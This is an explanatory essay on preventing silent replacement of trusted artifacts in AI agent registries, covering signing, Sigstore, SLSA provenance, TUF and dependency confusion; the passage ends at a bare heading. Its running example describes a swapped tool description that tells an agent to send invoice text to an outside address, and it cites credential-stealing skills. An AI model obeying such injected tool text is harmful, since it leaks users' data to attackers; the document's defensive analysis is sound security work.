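# Preventing the silent replacement of trusted artifacts in agent registries

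## What agent registries hold and how a trusted artifact can be swapped

An agent registry is a service that lists, and sometimes hosts, the components that AI agents find and load. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the usual picture of an agent as a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through a tool and observes the result. Many tools that once shipped with the agent now come from independent authors, some of whom the user has no reason to trust. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of open agent systems, points out that this makes tool integration a supply-chain problem. Public registries list tens of thousands of the servers that offer these tools.

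Registries are useful because people and agents can rely on a name. A company checks a tool once, approves it under its name and version, and lets its agents load it from then on. A silent swap changes what that name or version delivers without telling or asking the users, so the company's agents load the replacement under the approval given to the original.

### What agents load

An artifact is anything an agent loads from or through a registry. Artifacts familiar from ordinary software include code packages and container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Model files are also artifacts. Tool definitions, skills and agent cards are newer types.

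Tool definitions are part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that agents use to discover and call tools offered by a server. The agent's client software requests the server's list of tools and receives a name, a plain-language description and an input schema for each one. The model uses this text to choose tools and fill in their inputs, so anyone who can edit a description can steer the agent. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the list may change over time. A server that supports change notices should send one when its list changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. The server is therefore reporting its own changes, which a cautious user would want to hear about from someone else. The notice also covers only changes to the list, so a server can change the code behind a tool without triggering one if the list stays the same.

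A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent reads and follows. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the format, which has been an open standard since December 2025. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the folder to contain a file named SKILL.md and also allows scripts, reference documents and templates. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) rightly classes SKILL.md as operational text, even though it looks like documentation. An attacker can change what the agent does by changing one sentence in the file, without touching any code.

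An agent card describes a whole agent. In Google's A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol, the card is a small file that the operator publishes at a fixed place on its own domain, with the agent's name, address and abilities. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares this approach with four others. If someone swaps the card, other agents may send their requests to a different address.

### Three kinds of registry

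Some registries store the artifact itself, including npm and PyPI, the main package registries for JavaScript and Python, and Docker Hub, which stores container images. Users download the bytes from the registry and can, in principle, check them.

Other registries, such as Model Context Protocol's official MCP Registry (still in preview), store only a record that points elsewhere. For a tool that runs on the user's machine, the MCP Registry's record names a package on npm or a similar service. For a remote tool, the record gives a web address. Model Context Protocol's *Adding a new package registry* explains that the client uses the tool through that address instead of downloading it. So "the registry" can mean two linked services, each with its own accounts, storage and staff, and a fault in either can affect the user.

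A company's private catalog can also be a record-only registry. One example is Agent Registry from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which became generally available in August 2026 (AWS, 2026). In the preview that April, AWS described a feature that fetches tool schemas and descriptions from a live server and puts them into a record for an approver to review. The approver then sees a copy of the server's self-description from the time it was fetched.

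In the remaining kind, the provider behind the registry also runs the tool for the user. Google Cloud operates more than 50 MCP servers for its own services and lists such servers in its registry, and AWS has a companion service that lets customers deploy and run the agents and servers they register. The user has no copy of the running code, and any assurance about it has to come from the operator.

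Registries that host artifacts will probably coexist with directory services. Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) note in *AgentHub* that nearly all mainstream software registries are centralized and host both records and artifacts, and they expect that arrangement to be valuable for agent components too. But running an agent takes substantial hardware, so they think live agents will need directory services.

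### What a name, a version, a tag and a digest each fix

A sample record in the Model Context Protocol documentation has a name (`io.github.username/email-integration-mcp`), a version (1.0.0), and a pointer to version 1.0.0 of an npm package, but no digest.

A name identifies a tool and, through its namespace (the part reserved for one publisher), its supposed publisher, but it does not fix the tool's content. A version is the publisher's label for one release. People expect a version's content to stay the same, and some registries enforce this. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry FAQ*, nobody can edit a version's metadata after publication, much as on npm. However, the registry's software enforces this rule, so it binds only those who go through that software. Publishers deliberately move a movable tag, such as "latest", to each new release, so a user who follows the tag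 has agreed in advance to whatever that release contains.

A digest is computed from an artifact's exact bytes rather than assigned by anyone. The computation uses a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single byte changes the digest, and no known attack can find a second file with the same digest. Anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation.

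If an artifact's digest matches one recorded earlier, its bytes are the same as they were then. The match is not evidence of who wrote the artifact or whether it is safe, and a recorded digest helps only if someone checks the artifact against it. According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), researchers disclosed in September 2026 that four major coding agents fetched plugins by a fixed commit identifier but never verified that the files they ended up with matched it.

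The publisher can also sign the digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. The signature does not prove that the holder was the publisher rather than a thief, or that the publisher knew what was in the file. If the signed statement covers the bytes but not the name and version, an attacker can present an old release, with its genuine signature and known security holes, as the newest one.

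### AgentHub's account of what a registry needs

Pautsch and colleagues drew up their list by comparing established software registries with the newer agent directories. They arrived at six requirements:

- People and programs can search by what an agent does, and popularity does not decide the ranking.
- Publishers sign their entries and prove control of their namespaces, and revocations spread quickly.
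- Publishing stays open, with clear rules on names and takedowns.
- Records translate between MCP, A2A and other formats without losing meaning.
- Every version has a visible state, such as active, deprecated or revoked, with a date and a reason.
- Claims about abilities come with evidence that others can rerun.

To guard against silent swaps, the prototype separates what may change from what may not. The manifest, the file that describes an agent version, is first converted to a standard form, because two files with the same meaning can hash differently if their fields are in a different order. The registry then stores the manifest permanently under its own hash. Search indexes and lifecycle states are stored separately and can change freely. A client that fetches a manifest recomputes the hash and compares it with the digest the registry recorded, and signatures apply to that digest. Each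 change of state is recorded in an append-only log, and a lookup must not return a revoked version.

This basic design is sensible, but comparing digests alone gives less protection than it appears to. The registry supplies the digest, so an intruder who can rewrite both the manifest and the recorded digest will pass the check. Detecting that swap requires a signature or a digest the user saved earlier. The hash also covers only the manifest, not the running agent. The paper's sample manifest lists web addresses where the agent runs, and the agent's operator can replace the code behind those addresses without changing the manifest.

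Pautsch and colleagues have not tested the design against attackers either. Their published results are about search. With eight agents and 24 queries, the best text-search method ranked the right agent first 83% of the time. They had yet to run their planned experiments on malicious updates and forged identities.

### The invoice reader on Monday and on Thursday

Suppose a company's accounts department has an agent that prepares payments to suppliers. The agent uses a tool called "invoice-reader", version 1.4.2, which takes a scanned invoice and returns the supplier, amount, due date and bank account. On Monday the agent's owner, the person in the company responsible for it, reads the tool's code and definition and approves them. The approved content has a digest that begins 7c1e. On Thursday the same name and version refer to different content, with a digest that begins e40b. The tool's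 description now has an extra sentence instructing the model to send the text of every invoice to an outside address "for format checking", but the tool otherwise works as before.

The agent receives a tool with the right name, the right input schema and a slightly longer description. Unless the software around the model saved Monday's description, the new one can't be compared with it, and the model may treat the added sentence like any other instruction. The tool still reads the invoices correctly. Reid and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a compromised tool server keeps returning the data that agents expect, but with instructions hidden in the responses.

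The owner's approval of invoice-reader 1.4.2 correctly describes the artifact as it was on Monday, before the swap. The inventory still lists the same version, no alarm has gone off, and suppliers are getting paid. The owner can discover the swap with one comparison, but only if they recorded the original hash, 7c1e, and not just the version number.

The registry log's contents on Thursday depend on how the attacker made the swap. The log may contain an ordinary release from the publisher's account, or no new entry.

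### Six ways to make the swap

Some of the ways to swap a trusted artifact have well-known precedents in conventional software. *Supply chain threats*, part of the SLSA framework for securing software supply chains, groups these precedents by the stage at which the attacker gets in.

The simplest way to swap an artifact is to steal a publisher's account. The attacker logs in as the maker of invoice-reader and uploads a new file. In the Codecov case, an attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file in the storage bucket that users downloaded from directly. If a registry forbids overwriting, the attacker cannot replace version 1.4.2 and has to publish 1.4.3 or move the "latest" tag. Either change still reaches everyone who updates automatically. A dishonest publisher can do the same from their own account. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting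 more victims than ever* reported on attackers who cloned skills and added credential-stealing code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

An attacker who hijacks the build process can add malicious code to a package even when its source code is clean. The publisher then signs and releases the package in good faith. At SolarWinds, an attacker planted an implant in the build platform that injected malicious behavior during each build.

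An attacker who can write to the registry's storage can swap an artifact without involving a publisher. The attacker replaces the file behind version 1.4.2 directly. The rule against overwriting does not prevent this, because the publishing software enforces that rule and the attacker has bypassed it. Of the possible routes, this one most closely matches what happens on Thursday in the example.

Some registries also sign what they distribute. An attacker who steals a registry's signing key can make a replacement artifact pass the signature check, but still needs a way to deliver it to users, such as the registry's storage or a mirror (a server that redistributes copies of a registry's packages). Using a mirror is realistic, since one researcher managed to run mirrors for several popular package registries.

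A registry can also serve different content to different users, either because its operator is dishonest or because an intruder controls its responses. The accounts agent gets e40b while everybody else, including the publisher, gets 7c1e, so a publisher who downloads the tool to check it will find it intact. Customers could look for this by comparing what they receive, but a difference between their tool lists doesn't prove tampering, because the Model Context Protocol specification lets a server vary its list with the caller's authorization.

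Finally, whoever controls the remote service behind a record can change it while the record's address and the skill's link stay the same. The problem is older than agents. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant that found changes to back-end services after approval. In June 2026 a security firm showed how well this works on agents by replacing the content behind a reviewed skill's link. Hoppe (2026) reconstructs the demonstration in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) observes that such an attack does not change a hash of the skill's own files. Tools also change for reasons that may not be hostile. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 7 of 59 real tools changed their responses within eleven weeks although their version pins stayed the same.

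Applied to the invoice reader, the six routes leave different traces.

| Route | Needs a compromised registry? | Digest of what the user downloads | Registry's log on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen publisher account | No | Changes | An ordinary release by the publisher |
| Hijacked build process | No | Changes | An ordinary release by the publisher |
| Altered registry storage | Yes | Changes | No new entry |
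| Stolen registry signing key | Yes, at least the key | Changes | No new entry if the bytes come from a mirror |
| Different content for different users | Yes | Changes for the targeted user only | The entry that matches everyone else's copy |
| Changed remote service | No, unless the registry runs the service | Stays the same, or there is no download | No new entry |

Half of the routes to swapping a trusted artifact leave the registry uncompromised and working as designed, so securing the registry is not enough. Digests alone are not enough either, because they do not fully address changes to a remote service.

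There are six main views on what should prevent a swap. The first is that the publisher's signature should determine whether a change is accepted, and the second is that no single registry key should be able to approve one. The third is that users should pin exact content, the fourth is that every change should go in a public log, and the fifth is that each release should require review and a change record. The sixth is that agents must check a tool's behavior as well as its bytes. Most designs combine several of these protections (AgentHub uses signatures, digests and a log), so the main disagreement is over which one must work when the others fail.

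## The view that the publisher's signature should decide

On this view, a registry may distribute artifacts but should not decide whether users accept them. The publisher signs each release. The user's own software verifies the signature before an agent loads anything, and it rejects whatever fails. Someone who breaks into the registry gains very little, because the publisher's signing key was never stored there.

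The invoice reader's publisher signed the file whose digest begins 7c1e. When the attacker puts e40b in the registry's storage on Thursday, the old signature doesn't match the new bytes and the attacker can't make a valid new one, so the accounts agent's software refuses the file the first time it tries to load it. The same check defeats an attacker who has stolen the registry's signing key, and a registry that serves e40b to only one customer. This one check therefore blocks all three of the routes that require a compromised registry.

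Signatures also have practical advantages over a saved digest. When the publisher releases version 1.4.3, the same rule accepts it, and nobody has to look up a new digest. The protection also stays with the artifact. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent framework, notes that an encrypted connection authenticates only the connection, whereas a signature remains valid after someone has cached the file or passed it through a registry.

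### The burden of a long-lived key

Traditionally, a publisher signs with the same private key for years. A thief who copies the key can sign e40b, and every user's check will pass. The publisher may not notice, since the original key is still there. Once users learn of the theft, they have reason to doubt everything the key ever signed. A publisher who loses the key can't sign releases until users have accepted a new one.

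Many publishers avoid the trouble by not signing. According to GitHub's *Why we're excited about the Sigstore general availability* (2022), developers signed their builds much less often than they should because of key management. Red Hat's research blog post *Who really built that?* (2026) still describes most teams as not signing at all. PyPI removed support for PGP, a long-established system of personal signing keys, and PyPI (2024) announced signed attestations in its place.

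### Keyless signing with Sigstore

Sigstore is an open-source signing service that replaces the long-lived key with one that exists for a few minutes. People call this "keyless" signing, which is a little misleading because there is still a key. The publisher instead keeps a lasting identity, such as an email login or an automated build workflow (a file of instructions that a build service runs to turn source code into a release).

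Suppose the invoice reader's publisher keeps its source code on GitHub, in a repository called `ledgerline/invoice-reader`, and makes releases with a workflow called `release.yml`. Following Sigstore's *Overview*, signing and checking a release would go like this:

1. The signing software, running inside the workflow, creates a new key pair in memory.
2. It obtains an identity token from GitHub. The token is a short-lived signed statement that this run belongs to `release.yml` in `ledgerline/invoice-reader`.
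3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow. Slides from the FOSDEM conference give the certificate's lifetime as ten minutes.
4. The software signs the release and destroys the private key.
5. It sends the artifact's digest, the signature and the public key to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which adds a timestamp.
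6. Later, the user's software checks that the signature matches the file, that Fulcio issued the certificate, and that the log entry dates the signature to the certificate's short lifetime. It also checks that the identity in the certificate is the one the user expects.

Because of the timestamp, a user can verify a signature in December even though its certificate expired in June.

Keyless signing moves the risk from the key to the login. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of the holder's identity, so an attacker who steals a token or can start the workflow gets a genuine certificate. But the attacker has to act while the token is valid, whereas a copied long-lived key works until someone revokes it. This seems a clear improvement, although users now depend on GitHub and Sigstore as well as the publisher.

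### Trusted publishing and provenance

The same kind of identity token can replace the password or upload key that a publisher uses at the registry. Under trusted publishing, the publisher tells the registry once which workflow may upload a package. The build platform then automatically obtains a short-lived token with limited permissions for each build (PyPI, 2025). The publisher no longer needs a password or upload key that attackers could steal. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, calls credentials "prime targets". PyPI introduced the method in 2023, and npm, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems have since adopted it, according to EuroPython's *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026). A publisher gets the full benefit only after deleting any old upload tokens, which a thief could still use.

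Trusted publishing is a check by the registry, so it doesn't by itself give users a publisher's signature they can verify. An intruder who writes directly to the registry's storage bypasses the upload check. Users can't repeat the check themselves because, as Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) notes, PyPI can't share the token with them. Attestations solve this problem by having the workflow use its identity to sign a statement about the file, which anyone can verify after downloading. Projects that combine trusted publishing with the standard GitHub upload tool produce attestations by default.

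Red Hat's *sigstore-a2a*, a library for signing agent cards, is one published example. Its attestation on PyPI contains the package's filename and SHA-256 digest, the repository `securesign/sigstore-a2a`, the commit (a saved state of the source code) and the workflow, `rh-release.yml`. A user can follow that commit back to the code.

SLSA provenance is a standard format for describing the build in more detail. It has three main parts, which might look like this for the invoice reader:

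| Part | What it records | Invoice-reader 1.4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The artifact's name and digest | `invoice-reader-1.4.2`, 7c1e… |
| `buildDefinition` | The inputs to the build, including repository, commit and workflow | `ledgerline/invoice-reader`, commit 52ab…, `release.yml` |
| `runDetails` | The builder (the service that ran the build) and the particular run | GitHub Actions, run 318 |

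The user's software computes the digest of the file it received and looks for it under `subject` in the attestation. On Thursday it computes e40b, finds 7c1e instead and refuses the file. If it also compares the name and version, it will catch an old release too. Users rely on the builder to run the stated instructions on the stated commit, so a hijacked build can still produce a malicious file with a valid attestation.

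### Why the user needs a rule about who may sign

Thursday's attacker can easily get past software that checks only whether a signature is valid. Anyone can open a GitHub account, and Sigstore issues certificates to anyone with a supported login. The attacker creates a repository called `ledger1ine/invoice-reader`, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, signs e40b from a workflow there, and puts the file and its new signature in the registry's storage. The software accepts the file because the signature is valid, the certificate is genuine and the log has an entry for it.

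Red Hat warns in its library's documentation that the simplest form of the `verify` command confirms that a signature is valid but doesn't establish whether the user should trust the signer. The user has to specify the expected repository, and preferably the workflow too. For the invoice reader, the rule would be to accept only files signed by `release.yml` in `ledgerline/invoice-reader`, with GitHub vouching for the identity. The workflow matters because a repository can have several, and one meant for testing might sign code that skipped the release checks.

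The rule must also come from somewhere the attacker can't reach. If the software gets the name of invoice-reader's publisher from the registry on Thursday, an intruder in the registry can supply `ledger1ine`. AgentHub has the same weakness when the registry supplies the digest for comparison. The agent's owner could have saved the rule on Monday, along with the approval. A new user has no saved rule and needs to learn the publisher's identity some other way, perhaps from the publisher's website. Signatures therefore make a first installation safer only for users who already know whose signature to expect.

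Finally, the software must refuse files that have no signature. Otherwise the attacker can skip the look-alike repository and simply delete the publisher's signature.

### Signed agent cards

In the A2A protocol, an agent's operator can sign its card, and a client contacting the agent can verify the signature, but neither is required to. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, cards "may" carry signatures, and clients "should" verify at least one before trusting a card. The signature covers the whole card except the signatures field. Before signing, the signer converts the card to a standard form, as AgentHub does with its manifests.

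The specification doesn't rule out the look-alike attack. A signature can come with a web address where the client can fetch the public key. An attacker who swaps the card can sign it with a new key and supply an address that serves the matching public key, and the signature will then pass the check of any client that trusts the address. Clients may keep their own store of trusted keys instead, but the specification doesn't require it. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) writes more generally that signing protects a card's integrity but doesn't establish identity, so the client must decide separately whether it trusts the organization behind the key.

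AG2 makes both signing and verification optional. A client that turns verification on rejects unsigned cards, because an attacker could otherwise strip the signature. It also checks cards that come from a registry or a local cache.

Red Hat has built a system that uses Sigstore to sign the card during the build and includes SLSA provenance. A program called the operator manages agents on a company's cluster of servers. It checks the signature, the expected repository and workflow, and the log entry, then records which commit the card came from. Companies can start in an audit mode that only reports failures. When they switch to enforcement, a card whose signature fails the check never becomes active.

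However, the operator still accepts cards with no Sigstore signature, even under enforcement. Red Hat allows this so that older cards keep working while teams adopt signing. That is understandable, but it undoes much of the protection. Red Hat's own threat description includes an attacker who substitutes a card in a registry or in the cluster's configuration, and that attacker can leave the signature out. The operator's status page would show that the card lacks provenance, but that helps only if someone checks it. The operator would close most of the gap if it recorded which agents have had signed cards and refused unsigned replacements for them, and it could still accept unsigned cards for other agents. Red Hat also labels the signing library a prototype that nobody should use in production.

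### Signed folders for skills and models

A signature on SKILL.md alone would leave an attacker free to change the scripts beside it. AI models raise a similar problem because they often consist of many files. The Model Signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) addresses both cases by covering a whole directory with one signature, stored in a separate file. The format provides a way to sign and verify, but publishers and users decide whether to require either.

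NVIDIA uses the format for its public catalog of agent skills, which held 110 skills in mid-2026. The publishing software drops any unsigned skill, but users decide whether to verify the signatures. In the catalog's quickstart, a single command installs skills, and checking a signature takes a separate tool and a second command.

Even users who run the check may miss an added file. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends strict verification, which fails if someone has added a file to the folder. But the sample commands in the catalog and in NVIDIA's announcement include an option to ignore unsigned files. When Python runs a script, it normally looks for supporting code in the script's folder first, so an added file called `json.py` could run in place of Python's standard JSON module without the attacker changing any signed file.

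Another weak point is that NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate they need for the check from the same repository as the skills. An intruder who controls the repository could replace the skill, the signature and the certificate together. A new user would not catch this without an earlier copy of the certificate to compare. NVIDIA describes its signing as a public experiment, and it could fix both problems fairly easily by changing the sample commands and publishing the certificate elsewhere as well.

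### InterSAGE's signed credentials

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes signing each agent's right to use a skill or tool. A skill's distributor signs a credential containing a digest of the skill's code. A remote tool's provider signs one containing the tool's address and a digest of its interface schema. Each credential also identifies the agent that holds it and lists the permissions that the skill or tool needs.

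When another agent finds this one through a registry, it must check four things before the two can work together:

- The distributor's or provider's signature is genuine.
- The credential belongs to this agent and not to some other.
- The permissions it requires are within the agent's approved limits.
- Nobody has revoked the credential, and it has not expired.

Verification is therefore compulsory in InterSAGE's design, but Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave performance tests and deployment experience to later publications.

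The design would catch a change to a skill's code, as long as the software compares the code with the signed digest each time it loads the skill. It protects tools less well, because the digest covers only a tool's interface and not the code behind its address. The extra sentence in the invoice reader's description would change the digest only if the schema includes descriptions.

InterSAGE also gives the registry a large role, which fits poorly with trusting publishers instead. A central registry signs every agent's identity card with its root key and maintains the list of revoked credentials. The security analysis assumes that nobody has compromised that key. An intruder who had it could vouch for fake publishers, and users would need their own record of a publisher's key to tell the real ones from the fakes.

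### How many artifacts have signatures, and how many users check

The best figures on adoption come from PyPI (2025). By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, which accounted for more than 20% of the files uploaded that year. These numbers give only a rough idea of how many files have attestations, since the default applies to projects that use the standard GitHub tool. But they suggest that publishers will adopt signing when it takes almost no work.

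Agent skills are further behind in adopting signatures. Bhardwaj (2026) reports in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that, as of February 2026, the marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, did not require publishers to sign their skills. The marketplace had more than 10,700 skills by mid-February, roughly a hundred times as many as NVIDIA's signed catalog.

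There seems to be no public count of how many users verify signatures, on PyPI or in any agent registry. This number matters most here, because a signature that nobody checks can't stop a swap. It may be low, given the four coding agents that never checked the plugin files they fetched. Registries could roughly estimate it by counting how often installation software requests attestations.

Unchecked attestations still have some use after an attack. Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, was using trusted publishing and attestations when attackers compromised it. Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, credits them with letting responders audit the malicious activity during and after the incident. A record like that would help the accounts department establish what happened on Thursday, but the invoices would already have gone to the attacker.

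## The view that no single registry key should be able to approve a change

When a publisher doesn't sign an artifact or a user doesn't check the signature, the user is trusting whatever the registry sends. Supporters of divided signing authority want to make that trust safer. They assume that someone will eventually break into the registry's server, so they split the power to approve changes among several keys and make sure the keys on the server are not enough to approve one. The best-known design is The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for distributing software. One of TUF's stated goals is to minimize the impact of a stolen key.

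### The attacks that led to TUF

In 2008, most Linux distributions relied on mirrors run by outside organizations. In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos and colleagues (2008) studied what a dishonest mirror could do. They invented a hosting company with a fictitious administrator, leased a server for $200 a month, applied to run official mirrors for five distributions, and found it trivial to get control of a mirror. They also examined ten package managers, the programs that download and install software, and found that a malicious mirror could compromise users of all ten without stealing a signing key.

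Three of the ten didn't check signatures at all. Others did, but a mirror could still serve them an old, validly signed package with a known security hole. YUM and urpmi were more exposed because they verified each package but not the index listing the other packages it needed. A mirror could edit that index to make every package require one old, vulnerable package, which anyone installing anything would then get too. Cappos and colleagues estimated that a mirror costing $50 a week could compromise between 150 and 1,500 computers a week, depending on the package manager.

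Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, considered the harder case of an attacker who has also stolen at least one signing key. They had recent examples to draw on. In August 2008 an intruder got into the server that Fedora used to sign its packages. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, so an intruder who had the old key could have sent out a replacement key too. Around the same time, an intruder at Red Hat signed malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program. Red Hat kept its key in special hardware and believed that nobody had copied it, but the intruder could get packages signed without a copy. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key.

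"Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems", the paper that introduced The Update Framework (TUF), concludes that no update system can survive the theft of all its keys, but that a well-designed one can survive the theft of some. TUF gives the least power to the keys that are most exposed, such as a key that has to be on a server because it signs every few minutes. A key that signs once a year can be kept in a safe, so TUF can trust it with more.

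### What each TUF role signs

TUF divides the registry's signing among four roles, each with its own keys and signed file. The storage and expiry details below come from *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013), a plan for using TUF at PyPI.

| Role | What its file states | Where PyPI would keep the key | File expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys count for each role, including root | Offline, with several holders | One year |
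| Targets | Which artifacts exist, with their digests and sizes | Offline | One year |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | On the server | One day |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | On the server | One day |

The targets role can delegate some of its work. For example, it could let Ledgerline, the invoice reader's publisher, sign a separate targets file that covers only names beginning with `ledgerline/`. Any role can also have a threshold, which TUF's *Roles and metadata* defines as the minimum number of the role's trusted keys that must sign.

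The user's software comes with a copy of the root file. When it looks for an update, it works through the other files in order:

1. It looks for a newer root file, moving up one version at a time. Enough of the old root keys must sign each new file, and so must enough of the new ones. In FINOS's TUF client, the software stops after accepting 32 new root files in one session.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date and that the version number hasn't gone down.
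3. It downloads the snapshot that the timestamp file names. No targets file may have a lower version number than it had last time.
4. It downloads the targets file it needs, in the version that the snapshot lists.
5. It downloads the artifact and compares its size and digest with those in the targets file.

PEP 458 lists ten attacks. Three only obstruct updates. A server can send endless data or send it extremely slowly, and a bad mirror can keep users from getting updates from good mirrors. Two misuse genuine files, by sending a trusted file other than the one requested or by demanding an unnecessary package, as in the YUM attack. The other five are malicious files, old versions, withheld updates, mixtures of versions, and reliance on too few keys.

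### An intruder with the server's keys

Suppose the invoice reader's registry uses TUF. Five people each hold a root key, and three of them must sign any new root file. The targets key is kept offline and signs the delegations of `ledgerline/` to Ledgerline and `scancore/` to the publisher of an image-reading library that the invoice reader needs. Each publisher signs its own list of files with a key only it holds, and each list expires 30 days after signing. The snapshot and timestamp keys are on the server.

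On Thursday an attacker takes over the server and copies both of those keys. Version 12 of Ledgerline's list gives the digest of invoice-reader 1.4.2 as 7c1e. The attacker replaces that file in the registry's storage with one whose digest is e40b. The accounts agent's software downloads the new file and rejects it because its digest doesn't match Ledgerline's list. The attacker can't change the list to match without Ledgerline's key.

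The attacker might instead reuse an old version of Ledgerline's list. Version 9 carries Ledgerline's genuine signature and offers invoice-reader 1.3.0, which has a known security hole. The attacker uses the stolen keys to sign a snapshot that lists version 9 as current. The accounts agent's software has already recorded version 12, so it rejects version 9. A new customer's software has no earlier record to compare it with and will accept version 9 if the list hasn't expired.

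The attacker can also hide new releases from all customers. On Friday Ledgerline releases version 1.4.3 to fix a security problem. The attacker withholds it and signs a fresh snapshot and timestamp every day, so customers' software finds no update to install. This can continue until version 12 of Ledgerline's list expires, up to 30 days after Ledgerline signed it. A dishonest mirror, which has none of the keys, could hide the release for only a day.

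Finally, the attacker can sign a snapshot that combines Ledgerline's current list with an old one from Scancore. A new customer would get the latest invoice reader with an outdated image library, although the registry never offered the two together. A returning customer's software would reject the snapshot if it had already received a newer Scancore list.

If the targets key is also on the server, the attacker can write a new targets file that delegates `ledgerline/` to a key of their own, use that key to sign a list containing e40b, and then sign a matching snapshot and timestamp. Every check then passes for both new and returning customers. A registry that uses TUF but keeps all its targets keys online is no better protected against this swap than one with a single signing key.

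The registry would still recover more easily. Three of the five root holders can sign a new root file that replaces the stolen keys, and customers' software will accept it without being reinstalled. The attacker can withhold the new file while still in control of the server, but can't forge a different one.

A threshold of three out of five also allows for two stolen keys or two lost ones. If each key had an independent 5% chance of theft in a given year, the chance of losing at least three would be

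10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 1 in 860. Real thefts aren't independent. Five colleagues who use the same type of laptop and answer the same phishing email are much less safe than this figure suggests, so a registry should choose holders who have little in common.

### PyPI's two plans

Kuppusamy and colleagues drew up two plans for PyPI, one with online signing and one with signing by publishers. Under the first, PEP 458, publishers do nothing new. PyPI's server adds each upload to a targets file and immediately signs that file with an online key. This protects users from malicious mirrors and delivery networks, which don't have the key, but Kuppusamy and colleagues say it doesn't protect them from someone who has compromised PyPI. For someone who already uses the system, TUF's files would add only an estimated 5–9% to the size of an average download.

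*PEP 480* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2014) lets publishers register their own keys and sign their own files. PyPI first records a new publisher key with an online key, so that the project is available at once. Every two weeks to a month, administrators move such projects to a list that they sign offline. Until then, an intruder at PyPI can substitute a different key. After the move, the intruder also needs the publisher's key to replace the project's files. Projects whose publishers never register a key stay exposed, and a signed project is still at risk if it depends on an unsigned package, which an attacker can target instead.

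PEP 480 helps less when someone steals a publisher's key. A thief who can also log in as the publisher can upload a release, and the registry's software will sign the snapshot and timestamp as it does for every upload. By Samuel and colleagues' standard, this is equivalent to having the snapshot and timestamp keys, which PEP 480's analysis says an attacker needs in addition to the publisher's key. By default a project needs only one maintainer's signature, so one stolen key and a login would be enough. Projects with several maintainers could require two signatures, but this would slow releases.

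PyPI does not seem to have put either plan into use, more than a decade after their publication. PEP 458 was still not in production in July 2024, according to EuroPython's *It's happening* (2024), and Open Source Security (2025) described it as unimplemented in May 2025. In August 2026, Python Enhancement Proposals' *Packaging PEPs* still listed PEP 458 as accepted rather than finished, and PEP 480 as a draft. The same index lists the standard for PyPI's publisher attestations as finished.

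The delay reflects engineering effort more than doubts about the design. TUF has had three independent security audits, and Docker's image-signing service has used it in production. But in a forum post, *PEP 458 current status and next steps (feedback requested)*, the developers called building it into PyPI's software a "drastic change" that would be hard to review and maintain. They turned to a separate service, Repository Service for TUF (RSTUF). A registry notifies RSTUF of each new file, and RSTUF then produces the signed TUF files. A new agent registry could probably adopt TUF more easily than PyPI, since it has fewer existing users and less old software to accommodate.

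Companies don't have to wait for public registries to do this. Open Source Security describes using RSTUF to keep a private list of outside software that a company has already checked. The accounts department could sign 7c1e into such a list on Monday, and an intruder at the public registry would have no key to change the list.

### Dependency confusion

TUF, as PyPI planned to use it, protects a single registry. Many companies use a private registry for their own tools and a public one for everything else, which can expose them to an attack called dependency confusion. The attacker publishes something on the public registry under the name of a private tool, usually with a higher version number, and the company's software picks it over the private tool. The company then gets different content under a name it trusts, even though the attacker hasn't broken into anything.

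The PyTorch machine-learning project suffered such an attack through an internal package called `torchtriton`. PyTorch hosted the package on its own repository but hadn't claimed the name on PyPI, so an attacker did. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) explains that Python's standard installer gathers files from every repository the user has configured and chooses the best match, regardless of where it came from. It proposed that repositories declare when they carry the same project, and that installers otherwise stop with an error. The proposal was provisionally accepted but was rejected after three years because nobody had met the conditions, which included working versions in PyPI, the installer and one other repository.

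Users can protect themselves through settings. Astral's *Package indexes* explains that its installer, uv, stops at the first registry that has the requested name, so a company that lists its private registry first will get its own copy. This protection fails if someone lists the registries in the wrong order or a build server overrides the setting. Checks on who may use a namespace, such as the MCP Registry's, don't solve the problem either, because they apply only to what people publish on that registry.

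### McCann's registry countersignatures

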